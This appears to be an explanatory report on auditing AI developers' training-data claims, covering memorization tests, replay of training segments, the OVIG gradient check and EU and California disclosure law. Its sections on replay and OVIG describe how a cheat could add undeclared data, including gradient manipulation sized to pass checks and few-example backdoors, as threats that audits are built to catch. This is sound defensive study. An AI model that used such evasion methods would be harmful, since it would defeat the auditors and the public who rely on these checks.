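Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sketches a scheme in which chips would occasionally save a piece of the weights they were working on, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for each saved piece. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the same idea among its proposals for checking compliance with treaties. It suggests testing these records by repeating parts of the training and by measuring how well each checkpoint has memorised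 the data it was recently trained on.

Choi and colleagues defined the problem formally and called it Proof-of-Training-Data. It resembles an older problem, Proof-of-Learning, in which someone proves that they own a model by showing checkpoints saved during its training. Researchers working on Proof-of-Learning only worry about cheats who use less compute than the original training did. A developer hiding its training data might be willing to use more, and it also knows the true training record.

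In an early version of their paper, Choi and colleagues say an auditor must establish both that the checkpoints came from training on the declared data and that the developer can't find a different dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. They don't prove that any test guarantees this. They propose checks that take little compute and catch the kinds of misreporting known at the time, but they acknowledge that these checks will almost certainly miss a record that is wrong about only a few documents.

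Shavit points out that the developer has to commit to a record before knowing which tests the auditor will run. This lets the auditor keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for undeclared nuclear activity.

### Recent data leave a temporary trace

A training step lowers the loss on the examples in its batch, and later steps on other examples partly undo this. In the first section's example, the one-weight model's loss on the example x = 3, y = 9 fell from 9 to 7.62 after a step on a batch that included it, then rose to 7.72 after a step on a different example.

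Choi and colleagues use this effect to check a record. The auditor runs each checkpoint on passages from the declared data and on held-out passages, which come from the same source but played no part in training. For each passage, the auditor calculates:

memorization = average loss on held-out passages − loss on this passage

change in memorization = memorization at this checkpoint − memorization at the previous one

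Subtracting from the held-out loss removes the general improvement that training brings on all text. Suppose the average losses at two consecutive checkpoints are:

| Passages | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| Declared for segment 1 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| Declared for segment 2 | 3.50 | 3.35 |

The loss falls in every row, but memorization distinguishes the segments. From the first checkpoint to the second, it falls from 0.05 to 0.02 for segment 1 and rises from zero to 0.05 for segment 2. An auditor would expect this pattern if the developer trained on segment 2 between the two checkpoints.

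The effect is too small for an auditor to tell much about a single passage. In a test on GPT-2, average memorization peaked at about 0.06, while the loss was above 3. But the auditor can average over thousands of passages and use checkpoints from just before and just after the model trained on them. Neither is possible in most of the membership tests in the previous section.

The auditor can use the same measurements to test the declared order. At each checkpoint, the auditor finds the median change in memorization across passages from the whole training set. If the passages declared for the latest segment were a random selection, about half would be above the median. The chance of 600 or more out of 1,000 being above it at random is less than one in a billion.

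### How much could the developer have left out?

A developer may claim to have trained a model on data that it didn't use, such as examples meant to make the model safer. Since the model wasn't trained on those passages, its results on them should resemble its results on held-out passages.

The auditor sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out passages have a change in memorization below it. Few passages from the latest segment should fall below it. Suppose 0.2% do when the record is accurate. If the developer secretly left half of the segment out of training, 10% of that half would fall below the threshold, along with 0.2% of the other half, for a total of 5.1% of the segment.

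In general, if a share κ of the segment is missing:

share below threshold = κ × held-out share + (1 − κ) × share in an honest record

The last term can't be negative, so:

κ ≤ share of declared passages below threshold ÷ share of held-out passages below threshold

In the example, the upper bound is 0.2 ÷ 10 = 2% for the honest record and 5.1 ÷ 10 = 51% for the record with half of the data missing. A low bound is good evidence that the developer used nearly all of the declared passages. A high bound doesn't prove an omission, since the model may have memorised little, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to examine more closely, for example by repeating them.

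The derivation assumes the missing passages are a random sample of the segment, which may not be true of a real omission. The estimate can also be slightly below the true share, as it was in some of the GPT-2 tests, because the proportion of missing passages under the threshold is never exactly 10%.

### Tying the record to one dataset

Even if the checkpoints fit the declared data, they might also fit a different dataset. As described in the section on finished weights, very different examples can lead to the same small classifier. Choi and colleagues try to rule out such alternatives by preventing the developer from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data.

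They use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows an efficient way to find a file that gives a chosen string. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together:

seed = hash(hash of item 1, hash of item 2, …, random number)

Publicly known programs turn this seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become the held-out set, so the developer can't choose those either. The 32-bit random number lets the developer start several runs on the same data.

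Suppose a developer trains on one dataset and later declares another that differs by one document. The declared dataset has a different hash, which gives a different seed and therefore a completely different order. Nearly all of its passages would be assigned to the wrong segments, and the order test would show no match. The auditor can recalculate the seed from the hashes of the items without reading the items.

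Shavit had suggested a different commitment, in which the chips store a hash of the data and settings at the start of training. The hash would prove when the developer fixed the dataset. In the later scheme, the training order depends on the dataset, so the evidence is in the checkpoints. Both schemes have to be in place before training begins, so neither can be added to a model that already exists.

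The test can show only which segment a passage belongs to, not its place within the segment. The developer has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data, because with only one, every order would look the same.

The argument about starting weights is less secure. It requires that different random starting weights lead to very different final weights, so that a developer can't find a start that leads to a chosen model. This is false for some simple models. With x = 3 and y = 9, the one-weight model settles at 3 from any starting value if the learning rate is small enough. Large networks seem to have many solutions that are far apart, partly because the neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ such arrangements. But Choi and colleagues describe their argument as informal and leave open exactly when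 it holds.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. Most tests used only 1% of each segment, or about 5 million tokens.

On average, the model's memorization of a segment was highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that segment. Assigning passages to segments in a different order from the one used in training made the pattern disappear, so it doesn't come from some passages being easier than others. The pattern persisted when the model went through the data twice in different random orders.

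They then left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data. The upper bound was close to zero for segments with no data missing and consistently separated them from segments with even 5% missing. The results were nearly the same whether the threshold marked off the lowest 10% or 20% of held-out passages.

They also tested records in which some checkpoints didn't come from the declared training. In one, the held-out loss looked normal, but the usual jump in memorization was missing. In another, the memorization of earlier segments stopped abruptly at one checkpoint. In an honest run it fades gradually, so a checkpoint should still show traces of several earlier segments.

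Choi and colleagues tested three Pythia models, which they hadn't trained themselves. The developer, EleutherAI, has published the exact order of the training data. Memorization was clearer in the larger models. In the model with 1 billion weights, even 0.1% of the data was enough to see the pattern in the middle of training, and the pattern was still visible at the end. In the model with 70 million weights, the pattern had almost vanished by the end, and only slightly more than half of the latest passages were above the median.

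The upper bound was useful for the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights but not for the smallest one. In the middle of that model's training, at least 6% of the latest passages fell below the 10% threshold even though nothing was missing, so the auditor could have ruled out only omissions of more than about 60%.

Saving checkpoints less often weakens the test somewhat. With 5,000 steps between checkpoints instead of 1,000, the bound for an honest record of the largest Pythia model was about 5%. An auditor could still detect large omissions, but couldn't tell a complete segment from one with a few percent missing.

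### What the checks cost

For each segment, the auditor needs the losses on 1% of the declared passages at two checkpoints, on an equally large sample of held-out passages, and on a sample of the same size from the rest of the training data. This makes four sets of losses, each on 1% as much text as the segment contains. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as a training step on the same text, so the check takes 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the computing used for training.

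That figure leaves out any repeated training, and at today's scale it still amounts to a lot of computing. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, it would equal the computing needed to train on about 79 billion tokens, nine times as many as in the whole GPT-2 run. A smaller sample might be enough, as it was for the largest Pythia model, and would reduce the computing in proportion.

### Does the trace survive longer training?

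None of the models in these experiments had more than 1 billion weights. Two studies from 2025 examined the same kind of memorization in larger models, although neither was designed to audit a declaration.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another. The method takes passages from the original model's training data and checks whether the suspected derivative is better at predicting those that came later in training. If the developer shuffled the data, a model with no connection to that training run would show no such trend except by chance. The size of chance effects is known exactly, so the false positive rate can be calculated, as with the random markers in the previous section.

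The correlations in Pythia and OLMo models were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with up to a million passages of 64 tokens each, they were far too large to be due to chance. The final version of one 7-billion-weight OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the order of that first pass was still detectable (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

The method also appears to have exposed an error in a declaration. According to its documentation, a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model was trained on a dataset from which EleutherAI had removed duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's losses followed the order of the version with duplicates. If the model had no connection to that order, the chance of such a strong match would be about 10⁻⁶⁰. Apparently nobody had noticed the discrepancy, although researchers often use this model to study how training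 works.

This is encouraging for auditors because the test needs no checkpoints from the middle of training. It checks which dataset a developer used and in what order, but not whether the declared list is complete. The correlation would probably remain if the developer had left a tenth of the data off the list.

The second study suggests that auditors need to know what a normal trace looks like before treating a weak one as suspicious. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) ran finished models on their own training batches in order, to find out where in training developers should put their best data. They tested 600 combinations of model and settings, using models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights.

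The finished model sometimes remembered earlier batches better than the last ones. In one run, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. Loss on new text kept falling after the drop, but the finished model did best on batches from before it. When the learning rate is very low, each batch changes the weights very little and leaves little trace. This fits what Choi and colleagues observed: memorization weakens towards the end of training, when developers normally lower the learning rate.

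With the AdamW optimizer, the shape of the curve depends mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on this quantity:

timescale = batch size ÷ (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

AdamW's weights behave like a running average of past updates, and the timescale is roughly the fraction of the run that the average covers. When Bergsma and colleagues kept the timescale, the schedule and the number of training tokens per weight constant, the curves for small and large models nearly matched, even when the large model took 1,000 times as much compute to train. An auditor could therefore train a small model with the declared settings to predict the large model's curve, though nobody seems to have tried this in an audit.

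They also found that the trace gets weaker as the number of tokens per weight rises. This may explain why the larger Pythia models gave clearer results. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per weight. The table compares the smaller Olmo 3 model, which Choi and colleagues did not test, with the models on which they tested the upper bound.

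| Model | Approximate tokens per weight | Upper bound on omitted data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, end of training | 70 | Close to zero for honest records |
| Pythia, 1 billion, middle of training | 150 | Close to zero for honest records |
| Pythia, 410 million, middle of training | 360 | Close to zero for honest records |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion, end of training | 850 | Not tested |
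| Pythia, 70 million, middle of training | 2,100 | Too high to be useful |

Olmo 3 falls between the models for which the bound worked and the one for which it didn't. If the trace is weak in Olmo 3, the order test could still detect it with a larger sample, since an effect half as strong takes about four times as many passages to detect. A larger sample wouldn't help the upper bound, which stays close to 100% if trained and held-out passages show nearly the same changes in memorization.

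### Data that the checks don't cover

The hash requires a complete dataset before training starts. A developer who receives data in large instalments can make a new hash for each one, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The model produces those attempts during training, so the developer can't commit to them in advance. Shavit called this an unsolved problem, and Reuel and colleagues list it among the method's limits. The problem matters more now than in 2023, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason and carry out long tasks.

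Memorization tests also can't reveal data that the developer used but didn't declare, because the auditor doesn't have those passages to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to a segment, the memorization results looked the same. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) likewise found that this kind of check doesn't reliably detect added data.

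## What does repeating parts of the training add to the check?

Training on undeclared data changes a model's weights, so an auditor can look for the effect without seeing the data. In a procedure called replay, the auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data declared for the next segment of training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the record.

The one-weight model from the first section started at 2, moved to 2.08 after its first batch, and ended at 2.0736 after a second step on x = 2 and y = 4. If the developer saved only the first and last values and declared only the first batch, the replay would end at 2.08 instead of 2.0736. This mismatch would show that the declaration is wrong, but not what is missing from it.

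Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

normalized error = distance between the replayed and recorded ends ÷ average distance from the start to the two ends

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching weights. In the example, the two ends are 0.0064 apart and lie 0.08 and 0.0736 from the start. The average of those last two distances is 0.0768, so the normalized error is 0.0064 ÷ 0.0768, or about 8%. Dividing by the movement lets the auditor compare segments in which the weights moved a lot with segments in which they barely moved.

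Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Proof-of-Learning* as a way to prove ownership of a model. Along with the checkpoints, the owner saves the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. The hashes stop the owner from making up a more convenient dataset later.

Replay needs a full checkpoint, not just the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also restores the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and in the dataset. If any of this is missing, even an honest replay could diverge from the original training run.

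Replay also can't reveal what happened before the first checkpoint. A developer could train on undeclared data first and present the result as the starting weights. Jia and colleagues therefore require starting weights that either look random or come with a training record. Their statistical test for randomness detected training after an average of seven steps on one image network and after a single step on another. Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose and instead calculate the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, as described in the previous section.

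### Why honest repetitions differ

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most developers use for training, may split a sum into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). Even the same GPU can produce different results if it schedules the work differently (*Hawkeye*, 2026).

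These differences are tiny after one step, but they grow because each later step starts from slightly different weights. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image network trained for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, or 78,000 steps. They expressed the error as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. When they repeated a single step, the error was about 0.1%. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, it was about 96%, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one.

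Auditors therefore have to replay short segments. Restarting from a checkpoint after each pass, or every 390 steps, kept the error well below that of a full repetition. It also worked better than the software's deterministic mode, which reduced the error for the full run only to 57%, slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

### Setting a tolerance

The auditor has to set an error tolerance larger than the error from an honest replay but smaller than the error a false declaration would cause. Jia and colleagues use the distance between two independently trained models as the upper limit. That limit may be suitable for an ownership dispute, but it is far too high for checking data, because adding a few documents would move the weights much less.

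The smallest tolerance an auditor can use depends on the hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated single training steps on small image classifiers. The weights differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU but by up to 10⁻⁶ on a different model of GPU. An auditor who measured the noise only on their own GPU might reject an honest record made on another model. A looser tolerance avoids this but leaves more room for false data. Suliman and colleagues found that an auditor could usually distinguish substituted training data from hardware noise.

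### Can replay find added data?

Choi and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 model from the previous section. They secretly added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of computer code to the first, tenth or last of its 18 segments. In both cases, the replayed weights differed from the recorded ones by more than the weights from repeated honest runs differed from each other. The memorization test had missed these additions.

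In a second experiment, researchers added about 3% more text of the same kind to one segment of the smallest Pythia model's training, and replay detected that too. But 5% of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, and 3% of a Pythia segment is about 65 million, enough for hundreds of novels. The experiments don't show that replay would detect an addition as small as one novel or one patient's record.

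An auditor can often guess which segments to replay from the distance between the weights at two checkpoints. Extra data usually mean extra training steps, which move the weights further, so this distance may be unusually large. In the GPT-2 tests, it rose visibly in the altered segments. A developer could hide the rise by leaving out some declared data to make room for the undeclared data, but the memorization test might then detect the omission.

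Adding data to every segment would raise all the distances together, so none would stand out. Choi and colleagues therefore also replay some randomly chosen segments. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments can still go undetected, because it may not visibly raise the distances and a random selection will probably miss those segments.

### How many segments does the auditor need to replay?

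Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, 10 of which contain undeclared data, and the auditor replays 50 at random. The chance that the first is clean is 990 in 1,000. If it is, the chance that the second is clean is 989 in 999, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives about a 60% chance that all 50 are clean, so the auditor has only about a 40% chance of replaying at least one affected segment. The table gives the chance for other cases.

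| Affected segments | 50 replayed | 100 replayed | 250 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 94% |
| 100 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random replay is therefore good at finding data spread throughout the training but poor at finding data concentrated in one place. The chances above assume that the auditor recognises every affected segment they replay. If they recognised only half of them, the chance of catching the developer in the first example would fall from 40% to about 22%.

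The developer also mustn't know in advance which segments the auditor will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first publishes a hash of the checkpoints from each pass through the data. A random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments are checked. The developer can then delete the other checkpoints from that pass to save storage.

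Replaying 5% of the segments takes about 5% as much computing as the original training. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, that would mean training on about 300 billion tokens, more than 30 times as many as in the entire GPT-2 run.

Auditors can sometimes use less computing by checking suspicious segments first. Jia and colleagues replay the segments whose weights changed most. Xia and colleagues rank individual training steps by sudden changes in the reported loss and by the size of the weight update, then choose more of their random checks from the highest-ranked steps. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates. But when the developer had skipped updates and the ranking missed them, the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random.

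Those savings are also somewhat optimistic, because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of which steps they had altered to calculate how many checks each method needed. A real auditor wouldn't have that knowledge. They tested altered learning rates and skipped updates, so the results don't show how well the ranking would find added data.

### Making the replay exact

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, using software that performs every sum in the same order on any supported hardware. Each random number depends only on a seed and a position, and the order of the data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. An auditor can repeat any training step on a single ordinary computer and should get the same weights, down to the last bit.

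Exact replay matters most for detecting small additions to the training data. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and that checks with a tolerance could miss those examples. With an exact replay, even one extra example in a step would almost certainly change some of the weights' final digits.

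However, an exact replay can reveal undeclared data only in the steps the auditor repeats. OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, at about 4.7 million per step, so the run had roughly 85,000 steps. If only one of them contained undeclared data, replaying a random 5% would have a 5% chance of finding it. Based on the speed reported for a machine with eight GPUs, one of those GPUs would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step and more than two years to repeat them all. Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work among many volunteers.

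Training was also about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, OPEN-1B trained on a tenth as many tokens as a comparable OLMo 2 model and scores lower on benchmarks. Developers of much larger models would probably be reluctant to accept such a slowdown for an audit.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, keep ordinary training software and look for a better way to distinguish the noise in honest training from real changes. They replay a segment as usual, then calculate the gradient on the same batch of examples at both the replayed and the recorded final weights, and compare the two gradients instead of the weights.

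In the one-weight example, the replay ends at a weight of 2.08, while the recorded final weight is 2.0736. For the example x = 3 and y = 9, the gradients at these weights are −16.56 and about −16.68, a difference of 0.115. For an example with x = 1, they would differ by only 0.013. The weight difference is the same, but it affects the prediction more when x is larger. A gradient comparison therefore partly reflects how much a weight difference affects the model's behaviour.

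Su and colleagues also compare gradients using many limits instead of a single number. Suppose the differences in four gradient entries are 1, 1, 1 and 1 in an honest replay and 0, 0, 0 and 2 after a small targeted change. The overall (Euclidean) distance is 2 in both cases, but the largest single difference is twice as large after the change. OVIG sorts the differences by size and sets a separate limit at 23 points along the list, from smallest to largest. It does this for absolute differences and again for differences relative to the size of the gradient entry. A segment passes only if its differences stay below every limit.

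Su and colleagues set these limits, called the boundary, by running honest training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recording the largest differences. They calibrated the boundary on 100 steps and tested it on the next 3,000, using language and image models. When the training configuration stayed the same, the boundary wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps.

False rejections add up over an audit. If each replay had an independent 0.433% chance of one, an honest developer would have about a 10% chance of at least one false rejection in 25 replays. For actual audits, Su and colleagues triple the limits. With the wider limits, the check rejected no honest segments in their main tests, but it rejected 1.1% when they calibrated the limits on maths problems and applied them to training on general instructions.

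The wider boundary caught every shortcut tested, including dropping a tenth of a batch, using lower numerical precision and altering the input data. The tests also included a more careful cheat who knows the boundary. This cheat mixes the gradient from an undeclared batch into the updates to make the model give particular wrong answers, but keeps the added part small enough to pass. Of these tests, this one is the closest to hiding training data.

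The table shows how often the manipulation succeeded when the auditor checked the overall distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, or used OVIG.

| Check and model | 1 step per segment | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance, BERT | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Weight distance, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| Weight distance, ResNet | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
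| OVIG, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weight test gets weaker as segments get longer because noise from honest training accumulates and the auditor has to allow for it. OVIG's results are encouraging, but Su and colleagues designed both the method and its test. Even if OVIG prevents the chosen wrong answers, it could miss an undeclared example that hardly changes the gradients and so stays within the boundary. A copyright holder might still care that the developer had used that example.

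OVIG added an estimated 14.3% to the computing needed for a training run of a million steps, assuming that a committee of five replays 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long. Five full replays of 5% of the run would add 25%, so the estimate appears to treat a replayed step as needing less computing than an original one. The audit would cover 25 of 500 segments, which gives it only a 5% chance of including a single altered segment. Su and colleagues compensate with a deposit that the company doing the training loses if it is caught.

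Saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of after every step cut the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996, from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. Most developers would never save a checkpoint after every step, so the reduction compared with normal practice is much smaller. These figures are also estimates for training only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion weights.

### From outsourced fine-tuning to large training runs

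OVIG is for outsourced post-training, in which a client pays another company to train an existing model further on a dataset the client chooses. The auditor therefore only has to check that the company followed instructions. A regulator checking a developer's own pre-training would have to rely on a dataset the developer declared, and Su and colleagues didn't test their boundary on such a run.

The developer would also have to store much more evidence. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, a checkpoint with Adam's running averages takes up at least 42 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Saving one every 1,000 steps would produce about 1,400 checkpoints, or 59 terabytes. A large developer can afford this storage, but the auditor would need enough suitable hardware to replay the segments.

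Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could do most of this work. The auditor would pick a segment, and the developer would repeat it on its own machines while saving checkpoints more often. For example, the developer could split a 1,000-step segment into 100 pieces of 10 steps. The auditor would then replay a few of these pieces, or ask the developer to divide them again until they were small enough for the auditor's hardware. They offer this as an idea for future research and haven't tested whether a dishonest developer could exploit it.

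## What access would an auditor need, and who has it today?

To replay a segment of training, an auditor needs two full checkpoints, the data declared for the steps between them, the code and suitable hardware. The finished weights are enough to test whether a developer trained the model on a particular novel, and some of these tests need only the model's token probabilities. The table lists the main kinds of access, starting with the least intrusive.

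| Access | Checks it allows | Who has it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of the training data | Comparing the developer's account with outside evidence, such as a website's record of visiting crawlers | Anyone, if the developer has published one |
| Internal documents and answers to questions | Looking for gaps and contradictions | The EU's AI Office; courts, in lawsuits |
| Finished weights | Membership inference and random markers; with the base model too, finding the subject of fine-tuning | Anyone, for open-weight models; the AI Office can request them for others |
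| Checkpoints, declared data and code | Testing for omitted data and a false order; replay | The developer; anyone, for a few open models such as Pythia |
| The gradient of each step | Recovering unknown examples from small batches | The developer, while the step is running |

More intrusive access isn't always more useful, since a gradient from large-scale pre-training covers too many tokens for current methods to recover the data. An auditor with checkpoints and data can calculate any gradient they need, so the access in the fourth row matters most for checking a declaration. Current disclosure laws mostly provide the access in the first two rows.

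### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of this summary, which covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, but in little detail. Developers give the amount of text, images or other material by choosing one of three very broad ranges, and they don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. They must name large public datasets, but they have to name private datasets obtained from third parties only if those are already publicly known.

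For scraped data, the developer lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000. If a large developer scraped a million domains, it would list 100,000, and a novelist whose website was among the other 900,000 couldn't tell from the list whether it had been scraped. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers tell such people on request whether they scraped a given domain. The list also doesn't show which pages the developer used from each domain.

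The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission explains in the same notice that the Office will not check whether a developer used any specific work. An author who suspects that a developer trained on a particular book has to use other means, such as a lawsuit.

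The duty took effect in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce it, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many had released updated models by then. Some developers have since revised their summaries. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for example, dates from July.

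Blankvoort and colleagues also drew up 242 measures for judging a summary on qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness. With these measures, a careful reader can spot a blank or vague answer, but would usually need outside evidence to spot a false one that is clear and complete.

California has a similar law, AB 2013. Its text, *Civil Code section 3111* of the California Civil Code, lists 12 topics that developers of generative AI must cover on their websites. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The number of data points can be a general range. The law calls for a "high-level summary" without defining the term, and it has no compliance mechanism of its own, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by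 January 1, 2026* (2025). The state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The resulting summaries leave an auditor little to test, because the methods in the previous two sections can refute only specific claims. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. If a membership test proved that OpenAI had trained on a certain blog, the summary would still be true, because the blog would count as public material.

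### xAI's challenge to the California law

Even this level of disclosure is in dispute. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company argues that training datasets are valuable because they are not public, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak about its product.

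California's attorney general replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, MLex reports in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). US courts generally let governments require factual statements about a product more readily than they let them compel other speech. The state also says xAI hasn't identified any specific trade secret that the law would make it reveal.

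In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. The judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. At the hearing on 18 November, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so the constitutional questions will still be open after it.

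The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments, if a court accepts them, would cast doubt on many other AI transparency rules, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Knight Institute filed a brief in support of disclosure, arguing that AB 2013 serves the public's interest in information and doesn't appear to burden xAI unduly (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

xAI's trade-secret objection is mainly about competitors reading what it publishes. It doesn't apply in the same way to an auditor who examines the data in confidence. But a confidential audit would involve far more sensitive material than a summary does, so developers would want strong guarantees that it could not leak.

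### What the AI Office can demand in private

The AI Office has the power to look inside a model. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested doesn't settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating a serious EU-level risk from one of the most advanced models. The first condition could cover a suspect training-data summary. The Office has ruled out checks on single works, but it might still want to test a broader claim, such as a developer's statement that it never trained on its users' conversations.

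The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to a model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's employees can see. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This could matter for an audit of training data, because a developer who saw which passages an auditor was testing could work out the auditor's methods and prepare for the next audit.

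The article on access doesn't mention training data, earlier checkpoints or gradients. A broad reading might cover them, since the list of possible access is open-ended and some employees can presumably see all three. But the article concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model" and the infrastructure that hosts it, and a developer could argue that the training data and earlier checkpoints are not part of the model. The article also doesn't require developers to save checkpoints or fix the order of their data in advance, so even an auditor with every legal power might find that the evidence no longer exists.

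The Office has started with documents and questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might know about undeclared data that no test would find.

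Technical audits would take staff as well as legal powers. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office would also need a lot of computing power, even for the memorization check.

Courts can order disclosure too, but a judge may have little evidence for deciding whether it is complete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a federal judge in California said this "seems rather fanciful to me". A statistical test on the whole collection could provide firmer evidence than the common sense the judge was relying on, but only if someone could find closely matched magazine articles that Meta certainly hadn't used.

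### Whoever checks the data may learn them

Better evidence for an auditor usually reveals more confidential information. The gradient of a small batch can contain enough information to reconstruct the batch. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records, an inspector who stores the gradients may also be storing the records in recoverable form. Such concerns helped end the Swedish heart failure project described earlier.

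With large batches, the gradients reveal much less about the training data, but the auditor then needs the declared data, so the developer has to disclose it anyway. Replaying the training also requires the code and full checkpoints. A stolen copy of a closed model's final checkpoint would let a rival run the model without paying to train it.

The EU relies on legal duties to protect these secrets. Under the European Commission's regulation, outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security measures, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The Commission must also consider any contracts they had with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. These rules give experts good reason to be careful, but they can't undo a leak. They would be even less reassuring under a treaty between rival states, where the inspectors might work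 for a government that wants the model.

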